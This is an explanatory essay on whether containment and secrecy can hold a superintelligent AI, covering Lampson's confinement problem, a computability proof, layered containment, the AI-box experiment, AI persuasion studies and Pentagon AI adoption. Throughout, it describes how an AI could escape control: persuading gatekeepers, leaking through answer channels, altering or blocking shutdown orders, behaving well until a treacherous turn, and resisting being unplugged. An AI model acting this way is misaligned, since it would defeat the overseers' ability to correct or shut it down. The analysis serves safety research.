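# Containment and secrecy as defences against a superintelligent AI when human planning is digital

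## What is the argument that containment and secrecy would fail?

Containment and secrecy are two proposed defences against a dangerous superintelligent AI. Containment uses technical, physical and procedural barriers to limit the AI's contact with the outside world, so that it can do little damage even if it tries. Secrecy works only while the AI does not know some fact, such as that a task is a test or what its operators will do if they decide to switch it off. The objection to both is that the people running these defences plan, talk and give orders through digital systems, and a very capable AI might be able to read those systems, change their contents or shut them down.

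A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including strategy, persuasion and computer security. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or humanity want, and alignment is the work of preventing that. If developers could be sure an AI was aligned, they would have little reason to contain it. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), pointed out that good behaviour in testing is little evidence of alignment, because a misaligned AI with enough foresight would also behave well while it was weak. Containment is supposed to give developers time to find out whether the AI is aligned. Secrecy is supposed to stop the AI from recognising their tests, since a test it recognises shows only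 how it behaves when it knows it is being watched.

Few people propose complete isolation, because an AI whose output nobody sees is useless. Containment therefore usually includes a gatekeeper, a person who decides whether the AI gets more access. The AI's computer may also be air-gapped, meaning that it has no network connection to other systems.

### The argument in four premises

1. A defence against a dangerous AI needs people to plan, communicate and coordinate.
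2. People do these things through digital systems.
3. A capable enough AI could read, alter or cut off those systems.
4. A defence that its adversary can read or alter may be defeated.

Therefore nobody can rely on containment or on secrecy.

Premise 1 is plausible even for an AI in a locked room, because somebody has to decide which questions to put to it, who reads the answers, what counts as an alarm and who shuts the AI down when one sounds. Bostrom added that an alarm is worth nothing if impatient managers simply restart the system. The people involved are also not always on the same side. A political scientist commenting on *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on control, objected to the other participants' loose use of "we", because even within one country, security agencies keep secrets from each other and compete for money and turf. Getting several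 such agencies to act together takes many messages.

The argument assumes that people usually send those messages digitally, which could be false in a given case. An institution may have an offline fallback that lets it keep working by paper, messenger or meeting when its digital systems are down or distrusted. But the argument only requires that some part of the plan reach a computer at some point, which is easy to believe of most plans. One participant's electronic diary entry might be enough, or a printed page that was first typed as a file.

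As worded, premise 3 leaves a gap, because an AI that can get into some digital systems cannot necessarily get into the ones that hold a particular plan. Infiltration means gaining access to or influence over an institution's systems, records or decisions without its informed consent. It can be partial, and organisations have ways to limit it. Least privilege gives each person or program only the access its task requires. Compartments divide information or authority so that each person or system has only the part it needs. The argument works only if the AI can reach enough of the right systems early enough to matter.

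The word "may" in premise 4 is deliberate, because some defences still work when the adversary knows about them. Multi-party authorisation, a rule that several people must each approve an action before it happens, is one example, though it can fail if the adversary can forge approvals. Whether a defence holds depends on its threat model, the statement of what an attacker is assumed to know, want and be able to do. A design that withstands an attacker who can only read data may fail against one who can also alter it.

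Using this argument against containment is also nearly circular. Containment exists to keep the AI away from other people's systems, so assuming that the AI can reach them means assuming that containment has already failed. The argument is not circular if the AI was already working inside those systems, drafting memos and sorting messages, before anyone thought of containing it. Nor is it circular if containment relies on ordinary office computing, with access lists and monitoring records that other AI systems maintain. The argument is therefore strongest when the AI is already embedded in an institution and weakest when it has only ever had access to its own machine. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, expects embedding to be the normal case. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he supposes that firms will deploy huge numbers of AIs throughout the economy because it is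 profitable, and that some of them will take part in high-level company decisions.

Shared systems also make safeguards vulnerable to what engineers call common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards that people had counted as independent. For example, an alarm, a chain of approvals and a shutdown order may all depend on the same messaging service.

### Reading, altering and cutting off

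The verbs in premise 3 follow an old division in computer security. Under definitions published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), information security protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Information is confidential if restrictions on who may see it hold, has integrity if nobody has improperly changed or destroyed it, and is available if people can access it reliably and in time. Clayton State University's *FIPS 199* page quotes the federal standard of that name, which lists the corresponding losses as unauthorised disclosure, unauthorised modification or destruction, and disruption of access.

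Suppose the head of an AI laboratory sends the night shift at a data centre an emergency order to shut down hall 4 at 2 a.m. If the AI reads the order at midnight, the order has lost its confidentiality. The staff still receive it unaltered and on time, and they obey it, but the AI has had two hours to prepare. If the AI changes the hall number on the way, the order has lost its integrity, and the staff turn off the wrong machines and report success. If the order never arrives, availability is lost. Nobody acts, and the head may take the silence for compliance.

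Different failures need different remedies. Encryption hides the text of the order but does not ensure its delivery. A telephone call back to the sender would catch the wrong hall number, provided that the telephone is not itself a digital system the same AI can reach, which it may well be. Keeping the order secret guards only against early reading. A shutdown procedure that is already public has no confidentiality to lose, but it still fails if an adversary alters or blocks the order that starts it. A containment scheme can therefore be public and still work as long as nobody can tamper with it, whereas a secrecy defence fails once the AI knows the secret.

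### At the source and in the world

Containment is a defence at the source, which tries to keep the AI from getting out. A defence in the world tries to stop the AI when it acts, for instance by protecting the infrastructure that an attack would have to go through. For some years most of the field took little interest in either. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* attributes part of that neglect to the AI-box experiment, a role-play in which a person acting as the AI often talked a gatekeeper into releasing it. The same post discusses renewed interest at RAND, a US think tank whose researchers have hypothesised that practical safeguards could hold against a superintelligence.

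The four premises apply more strongly to some of these defences than to others. A handful of people in one building can run a containment scheme largely by talking in person. Protecting power grids, laboratories and banks takes thousands of people in organisations that seldom meet, and they have no practical way to coordinate except over networks. However, these wider defences do not depend on a single gatekeeper's judgement, as containment can.

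Saying that nobody can rely on a defence is weaker than saying that it must fail, though titles in this literature tend to blur the difference. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider argues on logical and mathematical grounds that nobody can have complete control of an AI, defined as the ability to predict its actions fully and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. The argument rests partly on *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian, Fernandez Anta and colleagues, 2021), which uses computability theory to show that no procedure can determine in every case whether a program will do harm. Haider still recommends building imperfect containment, accepting a small error rate and focusing on detecting and limiting harmful behaviour.

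The more often a barrier is challenged, the lower its error rate has to be. If a barrier stops 99% of attempts, the chance that it fails at least once in a hundred independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Such a barrier is well worth having against a single attempt, or while people repair something else, but relying on it alone for years would be unwise.

### Bostrom's account of capability control

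Bostrom reached much the same view in 2014 by examining the options one at a time. He divided methods for controlling a superintelligence into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals and so belongs to alignment. He then divided capability control into four kinds.

Boxing confines the AI physically and restricts the information that leaves the box. Bostrom saw some value in it because it is fairly easy to do, works with most other methods, and is unlikely to cause a catastrophe that would not have happened anyway. But it makes the AI less useful, and it can give people a false sense of security if they rely on it. Its weak point is the human gatekeeper, because a superintelligence could be far better at persuasion than any human is at resisting it.

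Incentive methods make cooperation the better choice for the AI. In one version, the AI's goal is to receive secret number sequences, or keys, which its makers generate in advance, hand out one at a time and can destroy instantly. The first key gives the AI 99% of its maximum possible satisfaction, the second gives 99% of what remains, and so on. If rebelling always carries at least a 2% risk of forfeiting the next key, and cooperating carries less than a 1% risk, the AI does better by cooperating. On a scale where complete satisfaction is 1, steady cooperation is worth about 0.99 and rebellion at most about 0.98. This works only while the AI trusts its operators to hand over the keys and has no safer way to get them.

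Stunting means running the AI on slow hardware or giving it little information. An AI that is stunted too little may work out how to make itself more intelligent, while too much stunting makes it just another unintelligent piece of software. Bostrom was especially wary of withholding information and thought it imprudent to make this the main check on a superintelligence. Almost any fact can bear on almost any topic, and a good reasoner can learn something even from the choice of what to leave out.

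Finally, tripwires are tests that shut the system down if they detect dangerous activity, possibly without the AI knowing they exist. He thought they were important during development but doubted they would contain a full superintelligence.

Several of the capability control methods in this list depend on secrecy. The keys have to stay hidden, and tripwires work best when the AI does not know where they are. Bostrom also proposed putting the same question to several AIs and trusting only the answers they agreed on, which relies on hiding some details of each AI from the others. A loss of confidentiality would damage all of these methods at once.

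Bostrom advised treating capability control as a temporary and auxiliary measure, used alongside motivation selection while people work out how to get the AI's goals right. The guide *Superintelligence 13* gives another reason for this advice: a project that restrains its own AI can still lose to a less careful project that doesn't. The guide allows that this may be too gloomy, since a controlled AI might be nearly as useful as a trustworthy one, or might at least help its owners reach a more stable position. *Option control*, a later reworking of Bostrom's scheme, holds that an AI's options depend on both its abilities and its surroundings. It calls the idea that only a superintelligent agent could stop another one "worryingly plausible", but treats the question as open. It therefore keeps limits on options under consideration, even if some control over motives is also needed.

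Bostrom raised digital dependence most plainly in a 2015 talk, reported in IBTimes UK's *AI expert Nick Bostrom*. He said that a system is hard to shut off once people depend on it, and asked, "where is the off switch to the internet?" He had given the point less weight in the book, where he wrote that networked sensors, electronic payments and automated decision systems might speed an AI's rise. He doubted that they would change the outcome, because one compliant human helper could be enough. Premise 2, that people plan and communicate through digital systems, therefore matters less the more capable the AI is. It adds little to the case about Bostrom's superintelligence, but it may decide whether containment and secrecy would fail against an AI closer to human ability.

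### The premise in dispute

Most of the disagreement is about premise 3, that a capable enough AI could read, alter or cut off the systems people use. Early reviewers of Bostrom were unconvinced. The science writer Brian Clegg, whom *Superintelligence 13* quotes, thought the book had skipped over the obvious ways to switch an AI off by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station. The technology writer Kevin Kelly expected engineers to keep reprogramming AIs that misbehaved, as they always had, and found it hard to imagine how an AI would lock them out.

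In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading guide, the computer scientist Ernest Davis rejected the underlying assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Davis observed that Bostrom had emphasised the modest growth in brain size that separates humans from other apes but ignored the much larger growth that came before it. *The Power of Intelligence* adds that on some tasks even the most capable mind soon reaches a limit. In a chaotic system, for example, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so past a certain point more intelligence no longer improves prediction. Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND make the most general form of the objection in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*. They reject the idea that a superintelligence would be almost omnipotent, because it would still be bound by the limits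 of computation, information theory and physics.

Karnofsky can accept much of this, because his argument doesn't require AIs that are cleverer than people. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, equal to roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. If those copies coordinated, he argues, they might infiltrate computer systems worldwide until they could disable or control most other people's equipment. He concedes that the threat of being unplugged would make this harder, but thinks such a large population would probably find a way to protect itself from shutdown. However, several hundred million copies would need a great deal of electricity, which makes Clegg's point about the power station relevant again.

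## Can a superintelligent program be kept in a sealed system?

Containment is most likely to work when the AI has never had access to anything but its own machine, so this case is the fairest test of whether a barrier can hold at all. A barrier can fail because something leaks through it or because someone opens it. Computer scientists were studying leaks decades before any AI needed containing.

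### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that the data cannot reach the program's owner. Lampson assumed that ordinary access controls work, so the program cannot open files without permission. He was concerned with what could still leak through the program's legitimate work. For example, the owner has to receive a copy of the customer's bill, and a program that can influence the amount can encode something about the data in the figures. A standard bill format reduces this leak to a few bits, or a few tens of bits, but does not eliminate it.

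A program that does useful work has to change something outside itself, and anyone who can observe the change may learn something from it. Total isolation, under which the program never calls any other program, would prevent this. Lampson called that rule "quite impractical", because even reading and writing data involves the operating system. He therefore allowed a confined program to call another program if the other was also confined or was trusted. The operating system has to be trusted, and making it trustworthy means finding and blocking every path by which information could leave. Lampson thought the number of paths was large but finite, and he doubted that there was any rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system.

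He still argued that confinement was possible, though with drawbacks. His main remedy was masking, in which the customer decides what the program may put into each outgoing channel and the operating system enforces the decision, if necessary by slowing the program down. For the bill, the customer calculates the amount from published prices, so the program has no influence over it. If enforcement takes too many resources, the customer can accept some leakage and limit the amount.

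Masking doesn't work well for a superintelligence. It works for the bill because the customer can calculate the right amount, but nobody would build a superintelligence to get answers they could already work out. The channel that carries the answers has to stay open, so the operators can only narrow it. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* mentions a proposal by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to allow only yes-or-no answers, each of which carries a single bit. But twenty such answers can distinguish 2²⁰ messages, or about a million. Lampson also required a confined program to remember nothing between uses. This rule would make it harder for an AI to spread a message over many answers, but it would also prevent the AI from working on anything that takes more than one session.

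In one respect, a contained AI is easier to deal with than Lampson's program, which had an accomplice outside who knew where to look for leaked data. If nobody outside is looking for the AI's messages, including other copies of it, obscure channels are of little use to it, and most of the danger lies in the answers that its operators read and act on.

Lampson also noted that a program could harm its customer by not doing what its owner had promised. He saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program. The developers of a superintelligence would likewise want it certified as harmless before they released it.

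### What the computability proof rules out

The best-known argument that containment can never be guaranteed starts from the halting problem. The problem is to find a single procedure that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run for ever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no such procedure exists. If there were one, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, which would make the prediction wrong.

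Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result from halting to harm:

1. Assume there is a procedure, Harm, that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly determines whether running the program on that input would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Build a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. T is isolated from the outside world while it runs, so it does no harm itself. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T finishes, and only if T finishes.
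4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The result reveals whether T finishes on I.
5. This works for every T and every I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since no procedure can do that, Harm cannot exist.

One argument against containment rests on the assumptions that a superintelligent machine can run any program a general-purpose computer can run and that it can take at least one harmful action. Containment here means stopping the machine from acting when there is reason to predict harm and letting it act otherwise. No procedure can make that prediction in every case, so none can achieve containment in this sense.

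The proof is valid, but it shows much less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a checker that handles every program, always finishes and never makes a mistake. The theorem doesn't apply if the checker can lack any one of these properties.

A developer may need to check only one program, whereas the theorem is about an infinite family of questions and doesn't establish how hard any particular one is. A program that prints the number 4 and stops is plainly harmless. Engineers also prove properties of much larger programs, and Alfonseca and colleagues mention train scheduling as a field where they do so. They reply that these methods work only for very restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would take in the state of the whole world. That is a fair description of the methods. The proof also assumes a precise definition of harm, which nobody has. But these are practical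 obstacles that don't follow from the theorem, and more work might reduce them.

The paper's example of the busy beaver can also be used against its argument. A busy beaver is a tiny program that writes as many symbols as a program of its size can before it stops. The record holder among programs with five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps. When the paper came out in 2021, there were about 40 five-state programs that people believed would never stop but had not proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of them. People therefore solved the particular cases they cared about, even though the general problem remains undecidable.

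A developer can also accept a checker that wrongly rejects some harmless programs, as long as it approves only programs it can prove harmless. No harmful program gets past such a checker, and the theorem implies only that it must reject some harmless ones. It would immediately reject HaltHarm because of the harmful instruction at the end, even in cases where T runs for ever and the instruction never takes effect. The checker's usefulness depends on how many valuable programs it can approve. One that rejects everything is safe but useless, and a real superintelligence might be so complicated that even a more discerning checker would reject it.

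The theorem does not rule out physical isolation. Step 3 of the proof is in fact valid only because a program that is cut off from the world cannot hurt anyone. Keeping a machine sealed whatever it is computing requires no prediction, and fails the paper's definition of containment only because it also stops the machine from doing harmless things. Yampolskiy, whom Alfonseca and colleagues quote, concluded that an AI should never leave its box, a rule that people can follow without a checker. The seal may still leak for the reasons Lampson gave, which are unrelated to computability theory.

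Rice's theorem, a general result about what programs do, implies that no procedure can determine in every case whether a program is superintelligent. This limit matters more in practice than the previous theorem. Developers can test an AI's abilities, but they cannot expect a mathematical guarantee that it is still weak enough for their sealed system to contain.

### Layers and the price of isolation

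If a program can be perfectly sealed only when nobody uses it, developers have to decide how much usefulness to give up for safety. Turchin (2021) writes in *Catching Treacherous Turn* that a very effectively isolated AI would be "rather useless", fit only for abstract mathematical problems.

A small program that does nothing else can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language, so nobody has to trust the AI that produced the proof or even read its explanations. Much the same is true of any problem whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Most of what people want from a superintelligence can't be checked this way. To find out whether a new drug works, somebody has to make it and give it to patients, and by then the AI's output is already having effects outside the sealed system.

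Turchin himself proposes using many imperfect barriers at once, as a nuclear power station does. He collects more than fifty ideas and arranges them in four layers. The innermost is an AI designed to fail safely. The second limits the AI's abilities and shuts it down automatically if it starts to misbehave. The third isolates it from the outside world, and the fourth consists of emergency measures for stopping an AI that has got out. Turchin wants containment to stop a human-level AI from improving itself into a superintelligence. He compares this to a power station, where operators prevent a runaway chain reaction because the station is not built to contain a nuclear explosion.

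Containment depends heavily on noticing the treacherous turn, Bostrom's term for the moment when an AI that behaved well while it was weak begins to act against its operators. Turchin argues that an AI cannot start hiding a decision until it has made that decision, so there must be some interval in which a monitor could see the intention, though he allows that it could be as short as a millisecond. The monitor would also need to read the AI's reasoning, which he did not think possible with most neural networks of the time.

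In his calculation, a developer installs about thirty measures that each fail 90% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, which seems encouraging at first.

Independence is a strong assumption when a single intelligent adversary is working against all thirty measures. An AI that can defeat one can probably defeat several others, which is the problem of common-cause failure again. Suppose the developer thinks the AI is equally likely to be the kind Turchin's figure applies to or a much more capable kind, against which each measure fails 99.9% of the time. Against the more capable AI, the chance that all thirty fail is 0.999³⁰, or 97%. The developer's overall risk is the average of 4% for the first kind and 97% for the second, which is about 50%. Nearly all of that risk comes from uncertainty about how capable the AI is, and adding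 more weak layers would barely reduce it.

Turchin accepts that any containment system will fail eventually because the risk adds up with repeated use, so he recommends using the full AI as seldom as possible. If each question carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, a thousand questions leave about a 90% chance of no disaster. He suggests that the operators could do better by asking the AI once for the code of a narrow program that searches for life-extending drugs, and then using only that program. This reduces the number of questions, but the code is itself an answer from the contained AI, so somebody has to check it before running it. Checking a narrow program is still more likely to succeed than trying to verify a superintelligence.

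Turchin concludes that layered containment might well hold an AI of about human level but not a superintelligent one. He guesses that an AI equal to ten people working together would be useful and still controllable, and that one equal to more than a thousand would break most of the defences. He says the lower figure is intuitive, and no experiment supports either. The scheme also assumes a single program on a single computer. Turchin doesn't expect it to work against a distributed system, or against an AI that has people working with it. His general conclusion is still reasonable. The layers add safety when the AI is not much cleverer than the people who designed them, and they add less as the gap grows, though nobody knows how quickly.

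### The AI-box experiment

Even if the hardware is secure, someone usually has the authority to let the program out. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, was arguing with people who thought this was no great weakness because that person, the gatekeeper, could simply refuse. He offered to play the AI against them. The two players talked in a private text channel for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper could resolve in advance never to give in. Yudkowsky would pay a gatekeeper who held out $10 in the first game and $20 in the second.

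Yudkowsky wrote down the full rules only after those two games, though he says he followed the AI player's rules in both. Several rules favour the gatekeeper, who may reject good arguments for no reason and may drop out of character. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and the gatekeeper must release the AI deliberately, so a slip of the tongue doesn't count. Other rules favour the AI. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up and must decide alone, with no committee or friends to consult. The AI player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper asks to run on the AI. Neither player may reveal what happened in the game, apart from the result, unless both agree.

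Yudkowsky won both games. In a later essay, *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, he reports three more, played after people began offering him stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped playing. According to a page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Justin Corwin played the AI in another 26 games and often, but not always, got out. Those games had no time limit, and Corwin had approached the gatekeepers himself.

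These results are close to worthless as a measurement. Three wins in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to about 95%, and the gatekeepers were not a random sample of any population. Because the conversations are secret, nobody else can judge whether what persuaded the gatekeepers would also have persuaded a professional. The gatekeepers also knew that no AI would actually escape. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

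Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments do refute the one claim he set out to refute. Some people were sure that no words could make them open the box, and at least two of them opened it for a human typing to them. If a person can do this occasionally, it would be rash to assume that a superintelligence could not.

The AI-box game leaves out some of a real gatekeeper's best protections. A commenter on *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, an account of a game that the AI player lost, said he would respond to a plausible argument from a real AI by thinking about it overnight and asking other clever people. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI player can declare that the night has passed and carry on. The game also leaves out the danger of unintended release, because the AI wins only if the gatekeeper deliberately lets it out. A gatekeeper who refuses to do that but accepts a complicated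 design from the AI has not lost, even if a real AI could obviously use the design to escape. Real operators would have to decide whether to take that risk each time they considered using an answer.

### How persuasive AI is now

Researchers no longer need a human to play the AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI and human persuaders so far, with four experiments covering 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured the effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

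The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and later received another eight hours of coaching against the AI that had beaten them.

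| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, and an AI competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence over the control group, and the AI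 by about 21 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. Without those limits, it averaged 294 words a message with almost no delay, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. The narrow, slow channel that limits leaks would therefore also have made these AIs less persuasive. But the limits only brought the AI down to the level of the best humans, and a superintelligence might not need so many words. People may also be unable to sense when an AI is lying, since participants' impression that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

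When the researchers went back to the participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about elections but much less so about gatekeepers, because a gatekeeper only has to be convinced long enough to let the AI out.

Persuasion was the sole purpose of these conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when an AI slips its arguments into everyday use. They built a chatbot, had 3,160 people use it for four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.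 The other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. In a yes-or-no vote, these shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the smaller one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot had few openings to argue. It raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered it. But the estimated effect on those who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations, so the lack of openings doesn't fully explain the result. Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them.

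Velez and colleagues note that their chatbot was instructed to be restrained and that a determined company might achieve more. A misaligned AI that chose when to influence people might also achieve more. Their result is still reassuring about staff who use an AI for routine work and never discuss its confinement with it. It offers little reassurance about a gatekeeper whose job is to discuss with the AI whether to give it more access, because that is much closer to the open conversation that moved people ten times as far.

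A gatekeeper would at least know to expect persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some participants a few sentences warning that AI systems can be made to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in people's views by about 48%, which still left about half the effect. Telling people exactly which side the AI would argue for made no detectable further difference. Proper training might work much better than a short warning, but that is a guess.

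None of these experiments tested a trained gatekeeper. Participants broke no rule by changing their minds and lost at most a pound. They were discussing questions on which reasonable people disagree, whereas a gatekeeper would have standing orders and could lose their job for disobeying. A shift of 13 points on an opinion scale can't be converted into a probability that such a person would disobey. But the gatekeeper might talk to the AI every day for years, and the AI would be far more capable than anything in these studies and would need to succeed only once. A closer test would have current AIs spend weeks trying to persuade trained staff who are under a standing rule, have time to consult each other and face a real penalty for giving in.

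In Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, a single gatekeeper decides whether to let the AI out. A laboratory does not have to rely on one person's resolve. It can separate the people who talk to the AI from those who can change its access, and use multi-party authorisation so that several of the latter must agree to any change. The AI would then have to persuade people it never speaks to, through whatever the first group passes on to them, very likely by email.

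## How much do institutions depend on digital systems to plan and communicate?

Premise 2 is that people plan, communicate and coordinate through digital systems, as laboratory staff do when they pass on an AI's answers by email. Few people would deny that this is usually true, but dependence on digital systems comes in three degrees, and each gives an AI a different opportunity.

Institutions depend least on digital systems when people do the work themselves and use a computer only to record it, as with the minutes of a meeting. An AI that got into the computer could read the plan, but if it deleted the minutes, the people at the meeting would still know what they had decided. Dependence is greater when the work can't go ahead without the computer. If a hospital laboratory sends out results only over its network, anyone who cuts off the network also stops the results. Dependence is greatest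 when an AI drafts, summarises or decides something that people then act on. That AI can read or change the plan without breaking in, because people already use it to read and write the plan.

An institution can reach the highest degree of dependence without first reaching the middle one. For example, a team may have an AI draft a report that its members could still write by hand. The team can do without the AI only as long as it keeps people who have the knowledge and time to write the report.

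### Office work in the US military

The US Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, is a well-documented example of an institution moving towards the highest degree of dependence. On 9 December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial AI models, beginning with Google's Gemini. The War Department (2025) announced that AI had now reached every desktop in the Pentagon and on American bases around the world. Staff who logged in that day saw a pop-up message urging them to use AI. A senior Army official told DefenseScoop, a military technology news site, that people in the office wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. The message was genuine, but staff might have the same doubt about an emergency order that appeared on the same screens.

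About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before GenAI.mil. By April 2026 the platform had more than 1.2 million users, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). In *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*, Harper (2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior research official, said on 22 September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform. Mazol estimated that about 500,000 of them used generative AI nearly every day.

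These figures are hard to reconcile with others. Within two days of Mazol's speech, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly total larger than Mazol's total for the whole period since the launch. The officials may have been counting different things. In June the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, spoke of 1.5 million people "using AI every day", which looks like a count of everyone who had ever tried the platform. Mazol's half million is the most useful figure for judging dependence, since occasional users can presumably manage without the tool.

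Half a million is about one in six of the department's personnel. Gallup found a similar share of US employees, 16%, using AI at work daily as of August 2026, while 32% used it at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. Nearly half used it less often or never. In February the shares had been 13%, 28% and 50%, according to a survey of 23,717 employees reported in Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, so use grew steadily rather than explosively over those six months. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* adds that the benefits seem to lie mostly in individual tasks rather than in broader workplace systems.

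An average over all employees probably understates how much planners depend on digital systems. Jacob Glassman, another research official at the Pentagon, doubted that everyone there would ever use GenAI.mil, because the department employs many mechanics. But mechanics don't write the plans, and the people who do are more likely to spend the day at a computer.

Reports to Congress are the officials' favourite example of what the platform can do. Michael described an employee who loads the source papers and has the AI draft an annual report in five hours instead of 200. Glassman described a team that had too few people to write a report it owed Congress. He told them to do their best with GenAI.mil, and about a week later they called the result their best report in five years. Both men were promoting the platform, and neither said how anyone had checked the drafts for errors. Congress uses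 such reports to oversee the department, so a mistake in one could mislead people outside it.

Glassman's story also shows how a convenience can become a necessity. The department had recently lost experienced staff through a resignation scheme, and he presented AI as a way to cope with the shortage. If nobody hires replacements, the team may not be able to write next year's report without AI. Other changes also increase reliance on AI. In June 2026 the CDAO (2026), the Pentagon's digital and AI office, moved its search of more than 50,000 defence policy documents onto GenAI.mil and began retiring the old tool. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that staff could not bring a piece of work into the office unless they had run it through AI at least once.

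Another official told Vincent that colleagues should not oversell the progress. That official could do four hours of government work in 20 minutes at home with a commercial AI, but could not give GenAI.mil access to an email inbox or use it to build agents, which are AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The official's account seems to contradict the department's claim that its staff had created 100,000 agents by April. Most of those are probably chatbots customised for particular tasks, whereas the official wanted a program that could act in other systems. A chatbot that receives only what people paste into it has much less access to an institution's information than an agent that reads everyone's email.

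### Classified systems and war planning

Office work on GenAI.mil runs on an unclassified network, though much of it is sensitive. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the platform's models are cleared for the most sensitive unclassified data and that the military version of ChatGPT will support document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Mazol said the department would extend such models to its secret and top-secret networks and to special access programmes, which have even tighter restrictions. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that the department is also starting a pilot that uses AI to manage classification.

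Commercial AI models already run on classified networks outside GenAI.mil. About five months after GenAI.mil launched, the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy more of their AI on classified networks. According to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), Michael told an audience in June that secret and top-secret work needs a special cloud with an air gap. The air gap is meant to keep intruders out, but it does not separate the AI from the secrets because the department has installed the AI on the same side.

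Palantir's Maven Smart System is the military's main AI system for warfare. It combines intelligence and other data for commanders and helps them choose and time strikes faster. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that its users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, during a war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. According to Michael, people still drew up the target lists "independent of AI", and AI could help them decide when to strike. Even so, staff would probably struggle to coordinate 340 strikes a day by hand.

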